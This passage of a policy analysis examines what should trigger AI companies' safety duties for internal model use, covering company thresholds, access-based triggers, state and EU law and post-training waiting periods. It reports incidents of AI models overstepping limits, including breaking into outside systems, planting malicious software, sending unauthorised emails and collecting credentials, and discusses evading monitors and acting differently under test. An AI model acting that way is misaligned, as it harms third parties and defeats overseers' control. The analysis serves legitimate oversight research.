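Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than four incidents it had already reported that summer, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened during hacking tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection live. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have, as is normal in such tests.

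Anthropic found two recurring faults in Claude's behaviour. It tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to place malicious software in a public repository that programmers worldwide rely on.

One of the four incidents dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of its two research thresholds at the time. The same model had also misbehaved in early use by Anthropic's staff. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company's report on Opus 4.6, which mentions unauthorised emails and an excessive eagerness to collect login credentials. On Anthropic's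 own assessment, then, a model below the research threshold had already done this kind of harm. (Anthropic placed the later Mythos 5 below its revised threshold too, though METR was less sure.)

A threshold for research ability would catch such behaviour only by coincidence, because carelessness isn't an ability, and better models may even be more careful. Google's lower threshold, which covers stealth and situational awareness, is more relevant, and it requires Google to reassess high-risk internal deployments periodically. But it is meant to identify models that understand their situation and hide what they do. In these incidents, Claude was dangerous partly because its situational awareness was poor: it wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

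Anthropic has its own threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which doesn't depend on research ability either. Its published rating of this risk has been rising. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, after Mythos Preview, it still called the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risk low. In August, it raised the rating to low.

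Anthropic attributed the August change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic had given a copy of Claude access to internal documents and messages to review the draft, and that review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company". The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic trusted its own reassurances less, but only weak evidence of more dangerous models.

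The rating has had only limited outside review. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions.

Developers can fairly reply that they responded quickly and that the harms were small. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, Anthropic blames a failure of operational security as well as faults in Claude's behaviour. By then the company had built a system to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Anthropic says the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*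 (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. Anthropic took these steps without waiting for a model to reach any research threshold.

The reply is more convincing about severity than about detection. Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which came to light in August, about seven months after it happened. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The effort was impressive, but it came after the incidents. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic ran the original search only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it, and he doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model.

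Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's main analysis of misalignment leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic counts a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles. That definition can cover recklessness but not ordinary blunders.

Whether an agent causes harm by mistake or on purpose matters for understanding what is wrong with the model, but it makes little difference to the damage. Suppose an agent preparing training data misreads an instruction to remove duplicates and also drops most of the examples that teach the next model to refuse dangerous requests. The next model will be as badly trained as if the agent had dropped them on purpose. A saboteur would take more trouble to hide the change, but a reviewer who doesn't look will miss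 it in either case. With about 30,000 agents working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, even a rare mistake will happen often.

This is the most persuasive of the three criticisms because it concerns things that have already happened, in tests and in daily work. That doesn't mean every such agent needs a safety case, because the harms so far have been minor and the faults Anthropic identified call for reliable sandboxes, limited permissions and someone who reads the alerts.

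### Proportion, measurement and the largest risk

Developers also have a general defence for leaving these risks out. Safeguards take time and computing power, so a company should concentrate them where the potential harm is greatest and where it can tell whether a model has reached the dangerous level. In 2025 Anthropic made proportionality a principle of its policy, reserving its strictest safeguards for the most dangerous models and placing fewer restrictions on the rest. A company that had to write a full safety case for every internal use would probably write many bad ones, and the important one might get no more attention than the others.

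The proportionality argument is a good one for burdensome measures, such as security against a leading state or a halt to development. It doesn't justify leaving out less burdensome ones, and a single such measure can address several risks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in a government agency can pose practically the same risk as a malicious employee, and that agencies should extend the monitoring they already use for people to AI. AI companies could do the same. Recording every change to the training data, and requiring a second person's approval for important ones, would hinder a corrupt engineer, a chief executive with a hidden plan and a model attempting sabotage, and would also catch some honest mistakes.

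The argument from measurement is weaker. Estimates of research acceleration vary widely, while a company can tell fairly precisely how many people use a model without filters, or which agents can edit training data. Outsiders can also assess internal agents without a capability finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over about a month.

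The developers may be right that automated research is the largest risk, since it could make every other danger arrive sooner, but that doesn't justify ignoring the next-largest risk. Anthropic also argues in its August Risk Report that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. That argument supports duties for internal deployment in general but gives no particular reason to start them at research automation.

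### A missing safeguard or a missing trigger?

Developers have safeguards against internal risks that fall outside the research threshold, although critics sometimes unfairly treat all of these risks as unguarded. When Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below its research threshold in February 2026, it was already monitoring its staff's use of Claude for coding and the changes to its code. In August it described a review that it carries out before models go into internal use. Google has background checks. However, no published rule obliges the companies to keep these safeguards at a given level of danger.

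The contractors are an example of the opposite problem. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, safeguards on use covered internal users as well as customers. If a company wanted to give trusted users a version with weaker protections, Anthropic required equally good controls in their place, such as vetting, monitoring and logging. Anthropic already had a rule that should have prevented the gap, but the safeguard was still missing for eleven months.

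The two failures need different remedies. Another threshold would not have revealed that the filters were off, but an audit of who was using which version might have. A threshold is useful where a safeguard already works and the company might later be tempted to weaken it, because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised. A company can introduce improvised safeguards as soon as it discovers a problem, and Anthropic took only about a month to build its system for blocking escapes. But a company can withdraw such safeguards just as quickly. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to cut off live web access for its evaluations, and none governs when it may restore that access.

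## What else could trigger duties for internal deployment?

Factors other than research ability could also oblige a company to control its own use of a model, and OpenAI already ties such a duty to hacking ability. Companies and lawmakers have tried or proposed four other triggers: the model's ability to evade oversight, the access and trust people give it, the risk of its internal use causing a catastrophe, and a fixed point in its development, such as the end of training.

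### A model that can hide what it does

In April 2026, Google introduced a Stealth and Situational Awareness level, which doesn't depend on research skill. Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

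The coding agent might infer from a machine's name and an empty mailbox that it is in a test environment, and behave perfectly there. Later, on the company's real network, it might copy a forbidden file in pieces too small to set off an alarm. An agent could do both even if it were very bad at designing experiments.

Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal deployments. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Reviewers have to approve a high-risk internal deployment before it begins, as they do at the research levels. But Google doesn't require a safety case here or recommend a particular level of security for the weights. It considers the lighter treatment proportionate because it expects harm at this level to be significant rather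 than severe.

This trigger is cautious because "cannot rule out" means that any serious doubt counts against the model. Google's research-acceleration level applies only once AI progress has already sped up, so the stealth level could apply much earlier, perhaps before anyone relies on the agent for research.

Google weakens the rule with an exemption, though. It can accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make significant harm a real possibility. Evidence about a model's propensities comes largely from watching what it does, and a model at this level may recognise a test and change its behaviour. The exemption therefore relies on a kind of evidence that Google has reason to doubt once a model reaches the threshold. Google could look for better evidence, for instance by examining the model's inner workings,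 but the framework doesn't require it to.

The main expense is monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its own system takes about 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which gives a rough sense of scale, though Google could spend less by monitoring only high-risk uses. Testing is also difficult because a model that is good at hiding things may hide that ability too. The trigger also doesn't cover misuse by people. An employee who asks for help with a weapon is a danger even if the model is completely open about what it is doing.

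### What the model has access to

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", in its policy since February 2026, depends partly on how people use a model. A system reaches the threshold when people rely heavily on it, it has extensive access, and it is moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems widely used at major AI companies, where they could interfere with training or safety evidence, and later perhaps to systems in governments.

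The same weights can therefore be on either side of the threshold. The coding agent has little opportunity for sabotage if two hundred engineers can only ask it questions, but it may cross the threshold overnight, without becoming more capable, if they let it edit training data and stop checking most of its edits. Anthropic also counts sabotage that someone directs the system to carry out, deliberately or by accident, so the company doesn't have to show that the model has bad aims.

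At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic points out that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, which makes good records especially valuable. If an agent removes examples from a training set and a reviewer notices a week later, the company can use its records to restore them and train the model again.

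Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, and its own plan is only to report on the risk. The threshold doesn't require anyone's approval before an agent gets new permissions.

A practical advantage of basing a trigger on access rather than ability is that the company can easily reverse the condition that set it off. An administrator can withdraw a model's permission to edit training data in a minute, whereas nobody can reliably remove its ability to deceive. If keeping that permission requires a long safety argument, a manager has a reason to ask whether the model needs it.

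The drawback is constant bookkeeping. Someone has to know what every agent can reach, and permissions tend to accumulate. An engineer might widen an agent's access to finish a job and forget to narrow it again. Growing reliance is even harder to notice. Anthropic gives no number for "highly relied on" or "extensive access", so two people could disagree about when the agent crossed the threshold.

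Kwon and Casper consider a trigger of this kind for legislation. A law could apply when a system does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whether or not the company calls the work "research". They think this would target the risk well, but that regulators would struggle to verify what companies tell them. A cruder alternative, which is easier to verify and harder to game, is to limit the total computing power a company may use to run a model before the company meets the requirements.

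To illustrate the cruder limit with invented numbers, suppose each of the two hundred engineers uses five million tokens a day. Together they would use a billion a day and reach a limit of 30 billion in a month. The limit would also restrict how much anyone could do with the model before the safeguards were ready. But an agent needs only a few thousand tokens to make one harmful change to a training set, so the limit could miss the most dangerous use.

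### Any internal use that could cause a catastrophe

California and New York have chosen a wider trigger. Their laws select models mainly by size and require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using those models internally, whichever ability creates the risk.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Even before launch, a model could do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or another serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

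New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, has almost the same provisions on internal use. The European Union's AI Act addresses internal use less directly. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle".

| Law | Models covered | Before release | For internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
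| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public transparency report | A published method for assessing catastrophic risk, a review before "extensive" use, and confidential summaries every quarter |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A public transparency report | The same, and large developers must register |
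| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | A detailed Model Report | Risk assessment throughout the model's life and reports of serious incidents, if the Act covers the model |

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the coding agent's developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report until the end of May, when customers got access. But it would have to review its risk assessment when deciding whether to use the agent "extensively internally". It would also have to explain in its published framework how it assesses the risk that a model evades oversight.

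California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, and both require the report to specify whether the incident involved internal use. California also makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks and give monthly updates on the investigation of each concern. New York has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper.

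This trigger covers more than any company's threshold does. A developer that assesses internal use honestly has to consider an engineer who wants to make a pathogen, an agent that breaks out of a sandbox and a model that tampers with its successor. It doesn't first have to measure how much AI has accelerated its research. The duty also adds little work, since the company mostly has to write down and summarise an assessment that a careful developer would do anyway.

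The laws place a light burden on companies partly because they prescribe no safeguard. A company can assess the risk of letting employees use an unfiltered model, judge it acceptable and continue. The main constraint is that California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which is why OpenAI's wording about long-range autonomy became a possible legal problem.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check their claims. The report adds that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still has to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

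### How internal systems can slip through these laws

Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, neither state's law defined "extensive" internal use. Two hundred engineers using an agent every day for eight weeks would probably qualify. If the test is how many people use the model, six researchers running a thousand copies overnight might not, even though those copies could do far more of the company's research. "Extensive" could refer to the number of users, the length of use, the amount of work done or how much the company depends on the results, and these measures would give different answers.

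A further weakness is that internal systems keep changing. Companies release products in distinct versions because customers want stability, but they can retrain an internal agent every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, though each modification could have been too small to count under the criteria that the state laws let the company set. The next quarterly summary might mention the change, but by then staff could have been using the altered system for weeks.

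The EU has a better rule for this on paper. Under the Code of Practice, changes in a model's computing power or access to tools can require a new assessment. The company must also update its report when the model's abilities change materially, but the company decides what is material.

The EU's rules are also less certain to cover internal use at all. The Act applies to general-purpose models when a company places them on the market, and an internal model is never sold. But Kwon and Casper point to one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims. Under this recital, a model should count as placed on the market if a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but they argue that a company speeding up its commercial AI development shouldn't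 qualify.

This reading is plausible but untested, and it might also affect what companies must report. Kwon and Casper think EU regulators would mostly receive only a general description of a company's procedures for internal models, because the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company might also owe the detailed report. A regulator or court would have to settle whether it counts before anyone could rely on this reading.

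Verification is the hardest problem, because regulators in both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither law gives them a technical means of checking the summaries' accuracy. New York at least requires large developers to register and renew every two years, so its regulators know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would let the government demand code, training data and model weights, which is much deeper access than either state has. But the bill defines deployment as providing a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover a model that stays in that custody. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could ask for it.

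Kwon and Casper suggest collecting the underlying test data confidentially, as regulators do in banking and nuclear power. Another of their options is for a regulator to forbid a company to release models until it shows that it is following the rules on internal use, which takes advantage of the fact that launches are easy to see. The incentive would be strong for a company that depends on sales to customers but weak for one that planned to keep its best models to itself.

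### A date in the model's development

With the last kind of trigger, the duty begins when the company reaches a certain step, regardless of what the model can do, so nothing has to be measured.

Google already does a small version of this. When it finishes a post-training run, the stage that refines a model after its main training, it checks various versions of the model for meaningful new abilities, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. If the change looks large enough, Google may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. The end of the run triggers the check, so nobody has to suspect a problem first. But Google adds safeguards only if the results warrant them.

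Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go much further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, including risk assessment and a speed limit on self-improving AI. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training and deployment as well as public releases.

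Amodei suggests that the speed limit be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The rule is meant to distinguish the routine help that models have given for years, such as writing code to filter data, from a process in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

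Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for other work, so it could get wide access to the company's systems on the first day. Someone also has to decide whether fixing a bug in the training software counts as capabilities research.

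How much a waiting period matters depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finishes one every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of this research for about 16% of the time before its successor is ready:

14 / 90 ≈ 0.16

With a 90-day wait, the company would always be doing its research with the previous generation. If research sped up tenfold and a new model arrived every nine days, even the 14-day wait would be longer than the time between models. A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as research gets faster, without anyone having to measure the acceleration. This is an advantage over the research thresholds, although companies could weaken the requirement by making many small improvements and arguing that none was "significantly" better than the last.

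Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. This assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the acceleration, it would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. In Lifland's model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. If that is roughly right, restricting what models do inside the company slows progress more than postponing one training run.

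Critics consider the pledge far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude might need only six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Even a short delay puts a company at a disadvantage if it acts alone, since its rivals can use their newest models straight away.

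### Testing before staff use the model

Others want outsiders to examine a model before internal use begins. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) that asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

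*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one of the three main bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR Act takes the older approach of a check at launch, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models under all three bills.

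The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI research. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Unlike the companies' research thresholds, this power could restrain the research itself. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

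The bill is a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would set a minimum that states could exceed. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the doubled pace of progress that METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months is equivalent to three years at the normal pace.

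A date is easier for outsiders to check than an ability. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day most employees got access, so an auditor with similar records could establish when a duty began. A date-based trigger also covers dangers that nobody defined in advance. But it requires an assessment of every new frontier model, including the many that turn out to be harmless, and evaluators might rush the important assessments to keep up.

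A duty that begins only when staff use a model widely would miss a small team that gives a few powerful agents access to training runs. Starting the duty at the end of training would be early enough to cover both cases, but evaluators would still have to run the model to assess it, and that carries risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The rule would therefore have to require basic containment before the tests and the other safeguards afterwards. Neither starting date covers an old model that gets new permissions a year later.

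### Three cases

The table applies each trigger to three situations. In the first, testers run an agent that is good at hacking in an isolated environment, before anyone uses it for work. In the second, an employee asks an unfiltered internal model for help with a biological weapon. In the third, a team of agents designs and runs experiments for the next model, and people check only some of the results. The answers for evasion and access follow Google's and Anthropic's definitions, and those for catastrophic internal use follow California's law.

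| Trigger | Hacking agent in testing | Employee seeking weapons help | Model that runs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to evade oversight | Only if it is also stealthy and aware of its situation, and a test may not count as high-risk deployment | No, because the danger comes from the person | Yes, if the model is stealthy and aware enough |
| Reliance and access | Probably not, unless it escapes and gains access | No, because the model needs no special access to answer | Yes, if it can affect training or safety evidence |
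| Internal use that could cause a catastrophe | Yes for the general risk assessment, but a test may not be "extensive" use | Yes, though the law prescribes no particular safeguard | Yes |
| End of training | Yes, if the rule requires containment during tests | Yes, if the assessment covers insiders and unfiltered versions | Yes for a new model, but not for an old one with new permissions |
| Start of wide staff use | No | Only once the model is in wide use, and if the assessment covers insiders | Not if a small team runs the agents first |
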